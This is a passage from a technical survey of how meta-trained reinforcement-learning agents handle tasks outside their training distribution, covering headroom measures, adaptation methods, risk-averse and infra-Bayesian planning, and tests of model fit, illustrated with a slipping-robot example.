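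The robot's certainty reflects only a comparison between "dry" and "wet". A high posterior probability means that one model has predicted the data better than the others in the prior, which can happen even when all of them fit badly. Comparing the predictions with the data is a better test, and it would expose the error on the floor with a slip probability of 0.3. "Wet" predicts about 50 slips in 100 fast steps, and a count of 30 is four standard deviations below that. A robot that has become careful, however, doesn't take those 100 fast steps. On the floor with the machine, the robot does take many fast steps, but the test still misses the problem because slips occur exactly as often as the robot predicts.

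## How do trained adaptive agents perform outside their training tasks?

The robots in the last section applied Bayes' rule exactly, so we could calculate their errors. A meta-trained network only approximates the rule, mainly on histories like those in its training, so we need experiments to find out how it behaves on other histories. A typical experiment varies a hidden quantity during training, such as the wind, a robot's mass or the position of a goal. It then tests the agent on out-of-distribution tasks, where that quantity takes values outside the training distribution.

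### Do the tests require inference?

A benchmark can vary a hidden parameter without giving the agent much reason to infer it. To detect this, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, define predictive headroom. This is the amount by which knowing the true context would improve the prediction of the next state, for a predictor that already has the current state and action:

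$$I(\theta; s' \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(T(\cdot \mid s,a;\theta)\,\|\,\bar T(\cdot \mid s,a)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $\bar T$ averages the kernels of all contexts, weighting each context by how often it occurs with that state and action in the data.

Suppose half the floors are dry, half are wet, and the robot's state shows only its position. A fast step has a headroom of about 0.10 nats, and a careful step has none. If the state also included counts of fast steps and slips, those counts would nearly always identify the floor after 20 fast steps. The headroom of a fast step would then be close to zero, even though dry and wet floors would still behave just as differently.

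The agent's position can serve the same purpose as that count. In Smirnov and colleagues' Wind task, an agent moves around a small walled grid, and a hidden wind may push it one extra cell along each axis after every action. They recorded 5,000 episodes in each of three environments and compared the kernels in three ways.

| Environment | Fixed reference set of states and actions, contexts at their prior weights | Visited states and actions, contexts at their prior weights | Visited states and actions, contexts as often as they occur there (headroom) |
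|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance (actions fail with a hidden probability) | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor (one of four hidden corners pulls on a moving mass) | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The first drop in the Wind row, of 29%, occurs because the agent often ends up against a wall, which blocks the drift and makes different winds have similar effects. The second drop removes 88% of what is left, because a predictor with no memory can mostly infer the wind from the agent's position. For example, an agent at the right-hand wall probably got there in a wind blowing to the right. Resistance also has low headroom, but this is because its kernels differ little to begin with.

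Smirnov and colleagues then moved the agent to a random position and direction at regular intervals, without changing the wind. Headroom was 0.078 without resets, 0.411 with a reset every ten steps and 0.723 with one every two. A reset erases the evidence accumulated in the agent's position, but it also returns the agent to open cells where winds have visibly different effects, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects of resetting. In Attractor, resetting position and velocity every ten steps raised headroom from 0.112 to 0.473, but resetting position alone raised it only to 0.143, because the velocity still carried evidence of the pull.

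This study used random actions, kept the context fixed within each episode, and trained no policy. A trained agent would visit other states and might face more or less headroom. Knowing the context can also be valuable to an agent when headroom is low. A robot that always steps carefully has zero headroom everywhere it goes, yet on a dry floor it would gain 1.1 per step if told the floor was dry. Headroom is most useful for interpreting null results. If adding an inference network barely improves predictions on a benchmark like Wind, the reason may be that the benchmark has almost no headroom.

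Many of the tests below change only the goal. In those tests, the transitions are the same in every task, so this kind of headroom is zero and the agent has to identify the task from its rewards.

### Adapting with and without weight updates

*On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) is an early systematic comparison of MAML, RL² and VariBAD. A learning algorithm is consistent if, with unlimited data, it would find the best solution to any task. MAML is conventionally considered consistent because it adapts by gradient descent. RL² and VariBAD are not, because their fixed weights may be unable to represent an unfamiliar task.

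To measure how much this matters in practice, Xiong and colleagues computed a score,

$$c = \frac{R_{\text{adapted}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}} - R_{\text{untrained}}},$$

where $R_{\text{scratch}}$ is the return of an agent trained from scratch on the test task. A score of 1 means that the meta-trained agent did as well as that specialist, 0 that it did no better than an untrained network, and a negative score that it did worse. They also tested versions of RL² and VariBAD that went on updating all their weights on the new task.

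| Algorithm | Goals in another quarter of a circle | The same, with reward only near the goal | Another range of running speeds | From a target speed to a direction | Between a two-legged and a four-legged body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², updated weights | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
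| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, updated weights | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

With fixed weights, RL² and VariBAD almost completely failed to adapt. Updating the weights recovered much of the lost performance, and VariBAD then matched or beat MAML in four of the five columns. But the recovery was slow. The agents had 2 million steps (20,000 episodes) on the first task, whereas RL² and VariBAD normally adapt within a few episodes. On that task, the updated versions usually took longer to reach their best performance than a new agent did. On the running task, prior training tended to save time if the new target speed was closer to the trained range than to zero, as in a move from speeds of 1–2 to speeds of 2–3.

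MAML's row shows zero because the agent failed to explore. If an agent is rewarded only near the goal and searches only where the training goals were, its returns are all zero, and so are its gradients. Xiong and colleagues confirmed that MAML's gradients stayed at zero throughout. VariBAD, trained on goals to the left, followed a fixed path left even when the goal was on the right. When they let its weights change, it began to wander and sometimes found the goal by chance, probably because its model of the environment and its value estimates kept changing even without rewards.

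Someone also has to decide when to start updating, because leaving updates on all the time slightly reduced performance on familiar tasks. Each test task stayed fixed for millions of steps, but a drifting environment wouldn't. A floor that changes once a day, for example, would change many times before an agent finished learning it this way.

Xiong and colleagues also tried continued meta-training on many tasks from the new distribution. RL² and VariBAD then scored higher on four of the five kinds of shift than after updating on a single task, while MAML scored lower on all five. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because continued meta-training was scored against an agent meta-trained from scratch on the new distribution. Against that agent, VariBAD scored between 0.66 and 1.06. Continued meta-training took 5 to 20 million steps and assumes that the designer can collect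 a new training set after the shift.

### Training on harder tasks

A designer can instead prepare for the shift in advance. In Lin, Thomas and colleagues' *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the method (AdMRL) picks its own training tasks and looks for the ones it handles worst. All tasks have the same dynamics and differ only in a reward parameter $\psi$, such as a target velocity, which the agent is told. The agent learns a model $\phi$ of the dynamics and plans a policy $\hat\pi_{\phi,\psi}$ in it for each task. Training seeks

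$$\min_\phi \max_\psi \Bigl[\,\max_\pi U(\pi,\psi) - U(\hat\pi_{\phi,\psi},\psi)\Bigr],$$

where $U$ is the real return. The bracket is the reward lost by planning with an imperfect model.

In each round, the agent first uses its model to plan for the current task, without collecting new data. It then collects real experience and improves the model and the policy until the policy is nearly optimal. Finally, comparing the initial and improved policies shows how the loss depends on $\psi$, and a gradient step moves $\psi$ towards a harder task.

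Lin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on target velocities between −3 and 3 along each of two axes, then tested it on targets outside that square, as far out as 5. Their method, AdMRL, lost less reward than two versions of the same method that drew training tasks at random, one from a uniform distribution and one from a Gaussian. Its model also predicted transitions in the new tasks more accurately. AdMRL probably did better because its search for training tasks quickly reaches the edge of the allowed range, where the robot runs fastest, so the model learns from fast movement. The paper reports the losses as heat maps and doesn't compare AdMRL with an agent trained on the wider range, so the remaining gap is hard to quantify.

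This is good evidence that the choice of training tasks affects performance beyond them, but weak evidence about hidden drift, because the agent knows each new target and the dynamics never change. The paper compares against the other meta-learning methods, MAML and PEARL (which infers a hidden vector from experience), only within the training range.

### A choice of several ranges

An agent trained for a wider range of tasks has more possibilities to rule out, so choosing how far to widen the range is itself a problem. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this problem for an agent that has to find a hidden goal and can return to it in every later episode. If the agent's exploration ends at goal $g$ with probability $d(g)$, finding that goal takes $1/d(g)$ episodes on average. The best exploration policy for a given distribution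 of goals makes $d(g)$ proportional to the square root of the goal's frequency.

If there are ten inner goals and ten outer ones, and 1% of the training tasks use an outer goal, the best policy for that distribution visits each inner goal with probability 0.091 and each outer goal with probability 0.009. On average, it needs about 11 episodes to find an inner goal and about 110 to find an outer one, while a policy that treats all 20 goals alike needs 20 episodes for any of them. With no outer goals in training, the best policy never visits them, so its expected loss on an outer goal is infinite. Ajay and colleagues prove the general version of this result, which isolates the exploration failure from the previous experiment.

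DiAMetR trains several policies, each against the worst task distribution within a given distance of the training distribution. That distance ranges from zero for the first policy to a large value for the last. To go beyond the training tasks, it learns a generative model of them and lets an adversary move through the model's latent space. After deployment, it treats each policy as a bandit arm and uses Thompson sampling to select one over 250 trial runs.

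Only one of the four main environments used by Ajay and colleagues has changing dynamics. In it, a simple robot crosses a plane in a hidden wind. The training winds had strengths up to 0.05, and the tests used successive bands of stronger wind, up to 0.09. In all four environments, DiAMetR matched or beat RL², VariBAD and HyperX, which rewards visits to novel states during training. As the test tasks moved further from the training tasks, DiAMetR's performance fell but its lead grew. Ajay and colleagues report these results as plots from four random seeds. They also gave the baselines 250 runs of fine-tuning, which had little effect. This fits the earlier result, where weight updates helped only after thousands of episodes.

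Keeping several policies was usually better than committing to one. The most cautious policy did worse when the shift was small, and an intermediate one did worse in some of the tests with larger shifts. But in a version of the navigation task with a reward at every step, a single intermediate policy did just as well, so the benefit of keeping several seems to depend on how hard the goal is to find.

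The wind test favours DiAMetR because wind adds a displacement to the next state, as does the hidden vector $z$ in the method's generative model, $s' = f(s,a) + Wz$. A model fitted to weak winds therefore extends naturally to stronger ones. A change that multiplied the effect of each action would not fit this form. Choosing a policy also takes 250 episodes of 25 steps, or 6,250 steps, during which the distribution of winds has to stay the same.

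### Filling the gaps between training tasks

If a designer samples only light and heavy robots for training, then by the log-loss argument, a network that learned this distribution perfectly would give the masses in between zero probability. It could then make the same mistake as the robot that was sure a floor with a slip probability of 0.3 was wet. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) fills such gaps in the prior with invented tasks.

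Their method (TAVT) encodes each training task as a vector. It trains the encoder so that distances between vectors match a measured difference between the tasks,

$$d(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Bigl[\,|R_i(s,a) - R_j(s,a)| + \eta\, W_2\bigl(P_i(\cdot \mid s,a), P_j(\cdot \mid s,a)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $R_i$ and $P_i$ are the rewards and kernel of task $i$, $W_2$ is a distance between probability distributions, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the dynamics. TAVT then mixes the vectors of several tasks. Some mixtures may go slightly beyond the originals. A decoder generates rewards and next states for each mixture, and the policy trains on these along with the real data.

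Kim and colleagues compared TAVT with eight other methods on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The table gives average success rates over five runs. In the "all goals" columns, training and test goals come from the whole region. In the "outer goals" columns, the agent trained only on goals in an inner region and was tested only on goals outside it.

| Method | Reach, all goals | Reach, outer goals | Push, all goals | Push, outer goals |
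|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| RL² | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| VariBAD | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| LDM (invented tasks, rewards only) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| PEARL | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| CCM (PEARL with contrastive learning) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Amago (a transformer) | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| MIER (updates a model by gradient steps) | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
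| TAVT | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

TAVT performed almost as well on unfamiliar goals as on familiar ones. On the push task, it scored 0.06 lower on unfamiliar goals, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.08 across its runs. RL² scored 0.60 lower on the same task. Some of the smaller differences probably mean little, since VariBAD and CCM did better on unfamiliar reaching goals than on familiar ones. When the test goals lay in the inner region and the training goals around it, TAVT succeeded 96% of the time at reaching and 98% at pushing. It used 10 million training steps, a tenth as many as MAML, RL², VariBAD and LDM.

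The tests with changing dynamics were less demanding. Kim and colleagues trained two walking robots with their body mass multiplied by 0 to 0.5 or by 3 to 3.5, then tested them at five multipliers between those ranges, from 0.75 to 2.75. On one robot, TAVT performed nearly as well as a version also trained on the test masses. But the best setting combined only 10% of each invented next state with 90% of one from a real transition, because larger invented shares made the agent overestimate its future rewards. Believable dynamics seem harder to invent than believable goals.

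### When the stored data mislead

Agents that must learn from stored data alone face a second shift, even in a familiar environment. Suppose the designer's records contain only fast steps on dry floors and only careful steps on wet ones. A network can then identify every floor in the records from the actions alone, without using any information about slips. After deployment, it would infer from its own first fast step that the floor was dry.

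Qian, Zhang and colleagues try to solve this problem with MetaSTAR, the method in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Let $Z$ be the network's representation of the task, $X_b$ the recorded states and actions, and $X_t$ the rewards and next states that followed. MetaSTAR builds on UNICORN, an earlier method that splits what $Z$ captures into two parts: $E = I(Z;X_t \mid X_b)$, which concerns the environment's responses, and $B = I(Z;X_b)$, which concerns the behaviour of whoever collected the data. The information that $Z$ carries about the true task is at least $E$ and at most $E + B$. With equally many dry and wet floors in the records above, $E$ is zero and $B$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, so the representation identifies the task perfectly but relies only on the data collector's behaviour.

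MetaSTAR is meant to raise $E$ by training a transformer to predict future states and rewards. The training objective also pulls together the representations of data segments from the same task and separates those from different tasks. During policy learning, a penalty lowers the value of actions that the data don't support. Qian and colleagues report that MetaSTAR beats earlier offline methods on sparse-reward and out-of-distribution tasks. The mechanism can work only if the records for each task include varied behaviour. The floor records contain no information about what a fast step does on a wet floor, so no training objective could recover it.

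### Interpolation, extrapolation and new dynamics

The phrase "out of distribution" covers very different tests. A robot might train on floors with slip probabilities from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.4 to 0.5. A floor at 0.3 then requires interpolation, and a floor at 0.8 requires extrapolation. A moving floor that carries the robot sideways has a new kind of dynamics that no slip probability describes.

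| Test | Training range | Test range | Kind of shift | Do the dynamics change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass, Kim and colleagues | 0–0.5 and 3–3.5 times normal | 0.75–2.75 times normal | Interpolation | Yes |
| Robot arm, Kim and colleagues | Inner goals | Outer goals | Extrapolation | No |
| Running velocity, Lin and colleagues | −3 to 3 on each axis | Outside that square, up to 5 | Extrapolation | No |
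| Wind, Ajay and colleagues | Up to 0.05 | Up to 0.09 | Extrapolation | Yes |
| Change of body, Xiong and colleagues | Two-legged or four-legged | The other body | New kind of dynamics | Yes |

The most impressive results are in the first three rows, where the dynamics stay the same or the test values lie between the training values. The wind test is the only one that extrapolates along a parameter of the dynamics, and its designers gave the model the right form. Only the change of body introduces a new kind of dynamics, and the agents needed up to 10 million further training steps to adapt to it. With fixed weights, RL² scored 0.00 and VariBAD scored 0.09. None of these tests changes the environment during an episode.

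Theory offers little reassurance about the harder rows. Let $p$ be the distribution of training tasks and $q$ that of test tasks, and let the total reward lie between 0 and $H$. The previous section's argument about wrong priors shows that any one policy's average reward differs between the two by at most $H$ times their total-variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$. Pinsker's inequality turns this into an information-theoretic bound:

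$$H\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \;\le\; H\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

If 30% of the training floors and 50% of the test floors are dry, the two bounds are $0.20H$ and $0.21H$, so both are informative. If one test floor in a hundred is oily and no training floor is, the information-theoretic bound on the right becomes infinite, while the bound on the left limits the difference to $0.01H$.

When the training and test ranges don't overlap, as in every row of the table, the total-variation distance is 1 and neither bound is informative. The distance depends only on how often tasks occur, not on how similar they are, so the bounds are the same for a test wind of 0.051 as for a much stronger one.

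A bound that does use similarity compares the kernels. Suppose that a test task has the same rewards as some training task, each between 0 and 1 per step, and that their transition probabilities differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation for every state and action. We can simulate both tasks so that their next states agree with probability at least $1-\delta$ at each step. As long as the histories agree, so do the agent's actions. The chance that they have separated by step $t$ is therefore at most $t\delta$, and the expected total rewards differ by at most

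$$\delta\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

If a robot trained on a floor with a slip probability of 0.50 makes a ten-step trip on a floor where the probability is 0.51, the result can change by at most 0.55 out of 10. For the oily floor, $\delta$ is 0.3 and the bound is 16.5, which is uninformative because the robot can't lose more than 10. The bound is just as uninformative for a simulated body whose next position follows exactly from its mass, because any change in mass, however small, leads to a different next state with certainty and makes $\delta$ equal to 1.

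## Which methods guard against a wrong prior, and what do they assume?

Those bounds become useless once the environment differs much from the training tasks, so an agent with a wrong prior needs other protection. It can give extra weight to bad outcomes it already considers possible, or avoid assigning exact probabilities to some of its models. It can also check whether any of its models fits the data, or ask a person for help. How well each method protects the agent depends on what its models include.

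### Planning for the worst share of outcomes

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, keep the Bayes-adaptive MDP but change what the agent maximises. Instead of the expected return, it maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the agent cares only about the worst fifth of cases, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary Bayes-optimal agent. For a random return $Z$, an equivalent definition is

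$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi}\, \mathbb{E}[\xi Z], \qquad 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

Here an imaginary adversary multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor $\xi$ of at most $1/\alpha$, and the new probabilities must still sum to one.

For example, the robot can take a level corridor, worth 0.5 per step, or a ramp, worth 1.6 per step if it is clear and nothing if it is icy. The Bayes-optimal robot gave ice a probability of 0.1 and took the ramp. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the adversary can raise that probability to 0.5. The ramp is then worth 0.8, so the robot still takes it. Once $\alpha$ is below about 0.145, the ramp is worth less than 0.5 and the robot chooses the corridor. But if the prior omits ice, multiplying its probability by $1/\alpha$ still gives zero, so the ramp looks worth 1.6 at every $\alpha$.

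In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the adversary can spend its budget on bad models or on bad luck. It can multiply the prior probability of model $\theta$ by $\delta(\theta)$, and the probability of each transition within that model by $\xi_\theta$. Rigter and colleagues prove that the CVaR is the lowest expected return the adversary can cause while keeping

$$\delta(\theta)\prod_t \xi_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

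for every model in the prior's support and every history.

Because the adversary can also distort the probabilities of chance outcomes, the method gives some protection against environments outside the prior. Suppose no history is more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely in the true environment as it is under the agent's prior. The adversary could then produce the true environment through one of its allowed distortions, so the policy's average return there is at least the CVaR. This protection weakens quickly as tasks get longer. For a robot that is sure the floor is wet, five slips in five fast steps are $1.6^5 \approx 10.5$ times as likely on the oily floor as it believes, so an $\alpha$ of 0.095 would cover the difference. For 20 slips in 20 fast steps, the factor is about 12,000 and $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.0001. No $\alpha$ covers the machine that makes some slips cost 100, because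 all of the robot's models give that cost zero probability.

The method also makes the agent cautious about randomness whose probabilities are already known. If the robot has one step left on a floor known to be dry, the worst fifth of fast steps is half slips and half clean steps, for an average of 0, so at $\alpha = 0.2$ the robot prefers a careful step. This matters less on a long trip, because good and bad luck largely cancel out in the total.

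Rigter and colleagues' planner extends BAMCP, the tree search through sampled environments, by adding a move for the adversary between the agent's action and the random next state. The adversary has a continuous range of moves, so the search adds them a few at a time, using the values found so far to pick promising ones. BAMCP saves computation by drawing one kernel per simulation, but the new planner can't do this because the adversary's allowed moves depend on the belief-averaged probabilities. It has to compute the posterior at every node, which rules out complicated priors.

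In one test, a simulated car crossed a road network with unknown travel times. The table gives average returns over 2,000 trips.

| Planner | Worst 3% of trips | Worst 20% of trips | All trips | Planning time per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 5.56 | 21.46 | 50.16 | 74 s |
| Risk-averse, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 18.91 | 27.76 | 38.33 | 205 s |
| Risk-averse, $\alpha = 0.03$ | 23.51 | 25.41 | 29.56 | 256 s |

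The risk-averse planner raised the average of the worst 3% of trips from about 6 to 24, but it lowered the overall average by 40%. In a second test, an agent started with 10 units and could bet six times on a game that its prior strongly favoured. At $\alpha = 0.03$ the risk-averse planner finished with an average of 10 units both overall and in the worst cases, so it hardly ever risked its money. BAMCP finished with 59 on average but lost everything in its worst 3% of runs.

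In both tests, Rigter and colleagues drew each true environment from the agent's own prior. The results therefore show that the planner manages risks the prior describes correctly, but the paper doesn't test a wrong prior.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR only to the posterior over transition probabilities, so an agent that knows the floor is dry goes fast. The extra caution shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of observations. This is desirable if the belief is approaching the truth, but the caution also disappears if the belief settles on a wrong model, because the agent no longer has a range of models to be pessimistic about.

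### Sets of models without weights

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, does not require every model to have a probability. The agent assigns exact probabilities only where it has grounds for them. It treats the rest as Knightian uncertainty and assumes the worst.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version. Its basic unit consists of a probability distribution $\mu$ over histories, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. If $f$ is the return of a history, the unit's value and the value of a set $\Psi$ of such units are

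$$a(f) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b, \qquad \underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f] = \min_{a\in\Psi} a(f).$$

The agent picks the policy with the highest $\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f]$. A designer can combine hypotheses by averaging them with weights, as in a Bayesian prior, or by including them in the set without weights. If the set contains only one unit, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian, which Aryal and colleagues confirmed in four test problems.

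When the agent makes an observation, each unit changes according to

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)f]\bigr),$$

where $L$ is 1 for histories that agree with the observation and 0 for the others. The agent then rescales the set. The new scale records how well the unit predicted the observation, as in Bayes' rule. The new offset keeps the return that the unit expected from histories that did not happen, which Bayes' rule would discard. This keeps the agent consistent over time, so that the plan with the best worst case at the start remains the best one as the observations arrive.

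This consistency can also prevent the agent from using what it learns. If the robot considers both "dry" and "wet" possible without assigning probabilities to either, its best plan is the robust one, and it steps carefully for the whole trip. To benefit from learning, it needs ordinary probabilities for at least some of its uncertainty.

Aryal and colleagues' main comparison, the trap bandit, combines both kinds. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but none to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents also assign a prior probability to the world being risky, and choose arms either greedily, by highest expected reward,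 or by Thompson sampling.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 |
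| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right one. The regrets in the table fit a catastrophe probability of 0.01 per pull, which means that one pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average. A greedy Bayesian that has worked out which arm yields more reward will avoid the trapped arm only if "risky" has a probability above 4%. The wrong prior of 1% is below that threshold, so the Bayesian with that prior mostly kept pulling the trapped arm until the catastrophe happened. A prior of 10% would still have been far too low, but it would probably have prevented most of the damage.

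In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret. Its median regret was 39.6, equivalent to 99 pulls of the worse arm, since the two arms differ by 0.4 per pull. The agent never treated the better arm as safe, because it judges an arm by the worst hypothesis in its set, and results without a catastrophe can't remove the "risky" hypothesis. The median doesn't reflect rare catastrophes, but including them doesn't change the ranking. A loss of 1,000 in 1.5% of runs adds an average of about 15 per run to the greedy Bayesian's regret, which is still well below 39.6.

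The risky world was among the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses in every run. The experiment therefore tests a prior with wrong weights, the same problem that worst-case priors address. If the designers had left the risky world out, the agent would have considered only safe worlds and pulled the trapped arm. The software also handles only problems with no changing state and small sets of hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

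### Learning which constraint holds

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, show how an agent can learn and still assume the worst. In their framework, a model $M$ assigns each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of outcome distributions. Nature may choose a different member of the set in every round, and its choices may depend on everything the agent has done so far. A model is true if nature always stays within its sets, so several models can be true at once. The best reward per round that a model guarantees is

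$$v_M = \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r],$$

where $r$ is the reward. Regret over $T$ rounds is $T v_M$ minus the agent's expected total reward, for the worst behaviour that $M$ allows.

Suppose the robot has three models of the floor, in which the slip probability of a fast step is at most 0.2, at most 0.3, or unrestricted. The models guarantee average rewards of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5 per step, and the robot secures the 0.5 by taking careful steps. If the true slip probability varies between 0.05 and 0.2 in any pattern, all three models are true. An algorithm with low regret against each model will then eventually average at least 1.2 per step, and it requires neither a drift law nor advance knowledge of which limit holds. If someone spills oil and the slip probability rises above 0.3, only the third model is true, and the guarantee falls to 0.5.

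This is much weaker than the usual grain-of-truth assumption, since the agent needs only a true constraint on the environment, not a full description of it. A designer can ensure that one model is true by including a model that allows any environment. But the guarantee is only as strong as the best true model provides, and in many problems the model that allows any environment guarantees nothing. The designer still has to think of constraints that are both true and useful.

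For tasks that restart in every episode, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ over $T$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. Halving the average regret per episode therefore takes four times as many episodes under the new bound, compared with eight times under the old one. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a similar bound.

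The framework also requires the agent to compute its reward from what it observes, so it doesn't cover the robot that never sees its repair bill. Permanent damage is also a problem, because if the robot can slide into a stairwell and stay there, a true model must allow zero reward in every later round, whatever the robot does. The model therefore can't guarantee any reward, even at the start.

### Testing whether any model fits

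A test of fit compares each model with the data, not just with the other models, so it can reject them all. Suppose the robot counts its slips over a number of fast steps. It rejects a floor type if the probability of at least that many slips, or of at most that many, is below 1% on that floor. After 20 steps, it rejects "dry" at seven or more slips, and "wet" at four or fewer or at 16 or more. After 100 steps, it rejects "dry" at three or fewer or at 19 or more, and "wet" at 37 or fewer or at 63 or more.

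| True slip probability | Chance of rejecting both types after 20 fast steps | After 100 fast steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (dry) | Almost 0 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | Almost 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 (wet) | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| 0.8 (oil) | 0.63 | Almost 1 |
| 0.1 for the first half, then 0.5 | Almost 0 | 0.96 |

The test usually detects oil within 20 steps. The floor with a slip probability of 0.3 takes longer, because 20 steps can't separate it from both of its neighbours. That is the floor on which the robot's model leads it to the wrong action. A robot stops collecting data once it switches to careful steps, so the designer would have to make it take fast steps for the test. On a wet floor, 100 fast steps earn 50 less than 100 careful steps would.

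The last row of the table shows a false discovery. The robot crossed two floors of known types, but their average looks like a third type. An agent that adds a new context whenever no existing one fits must therefore detect changes first, so that it tests each stretch separately.

*Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (Murillo-González and Liu, 2025) combines the two steps for robots on rough ground and in changing wind. Its change detector keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of steps since the last change. With each new observation, a run either continues or ends, and the detector weights both possibilities by how well the run's data predicted the observation. The prior probability of a change was 1 in 60 per step.

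Each context, or "situation", is a Gaussian distribution over a vector $x$ that combines the state, the action and the next state. When the detector reports a change, the method compares the $n$ most recent vectors with each stored situation, using the average distance

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{(x_i-\mu)^\top \Lambda\,(x_i-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the situation's mean and $\Lambda$ its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance. If even the nearest situation is too far away, the method stores a new one. A network that predicts the robot's movement receives a number identifying the current situation as an extra input, and a planner uses its predictions to choose actions.

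On the ground robot, the distance threshold for adding a new situation was 80. With vectors of 26 numbers, data from a stored situation would have an average distance of about 5, so the threshold allows large mismatches. Such a high threshold may be necessary because a covariance estimated from a few dozen observations can make new data from the same situation look distant.

Murillo-González and Liu trained the ground robot in simulation and then drove it over real mulch, grass, concrete and mud. With the new method, the robot finished the course in all ten trials, which it did with none of the other methods. On a steeper slope, it completed the descent with the new method but repeatedly rolled over with the strongest competitor, a hand-designed physical model. The margin was narrower in simulation, where the success rate on the hardest of four terrains was 0.86, against 0.82 for the physical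 model. After training on five million transitions, a simulated drone in switching winds earned 44% more reward overall with the new method than with the same predictor without situations. The drone was tested in the same winds it had trained on.

The method adds situations to its library only during training. After deployment, the robot uses the nearest situation however badly it fits, like the robot that mistakes a floor with a slip probability of 0.3 for a wet one. This works if the nearest situation calls for the right action, as it probably did on much of the new terrain. Murillo-González and Liu expect performance to fall when the dynamics are unlike anything in the library. They suggest watching for a lasting rise in prediction error and then switching to a safe mode or asking a person, but they leave this to future work.

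Letting the library grow after deployment would require removing the restriction and retraining the prediction network, which has never trained on the number that identifies a new situation. Until the robot had collected enough data to retrain the network, it could detect that its models were wrong but could not select suitable actions. As with the switching filter, a higher prior probability of a change makes the detector faster but causes more false alarms.

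Even a good test can check only the agent's predictions and the actions it takes. It therefore misses the repair bills beside the machine, which the robot never sees, and the motor wear that the running robot's drift law models as external. A rare disaster also produces no data until it happens. If each pull of the trapped arm has a 0.01 probability of disaster, 37% of agents would see none in 100 pulls.

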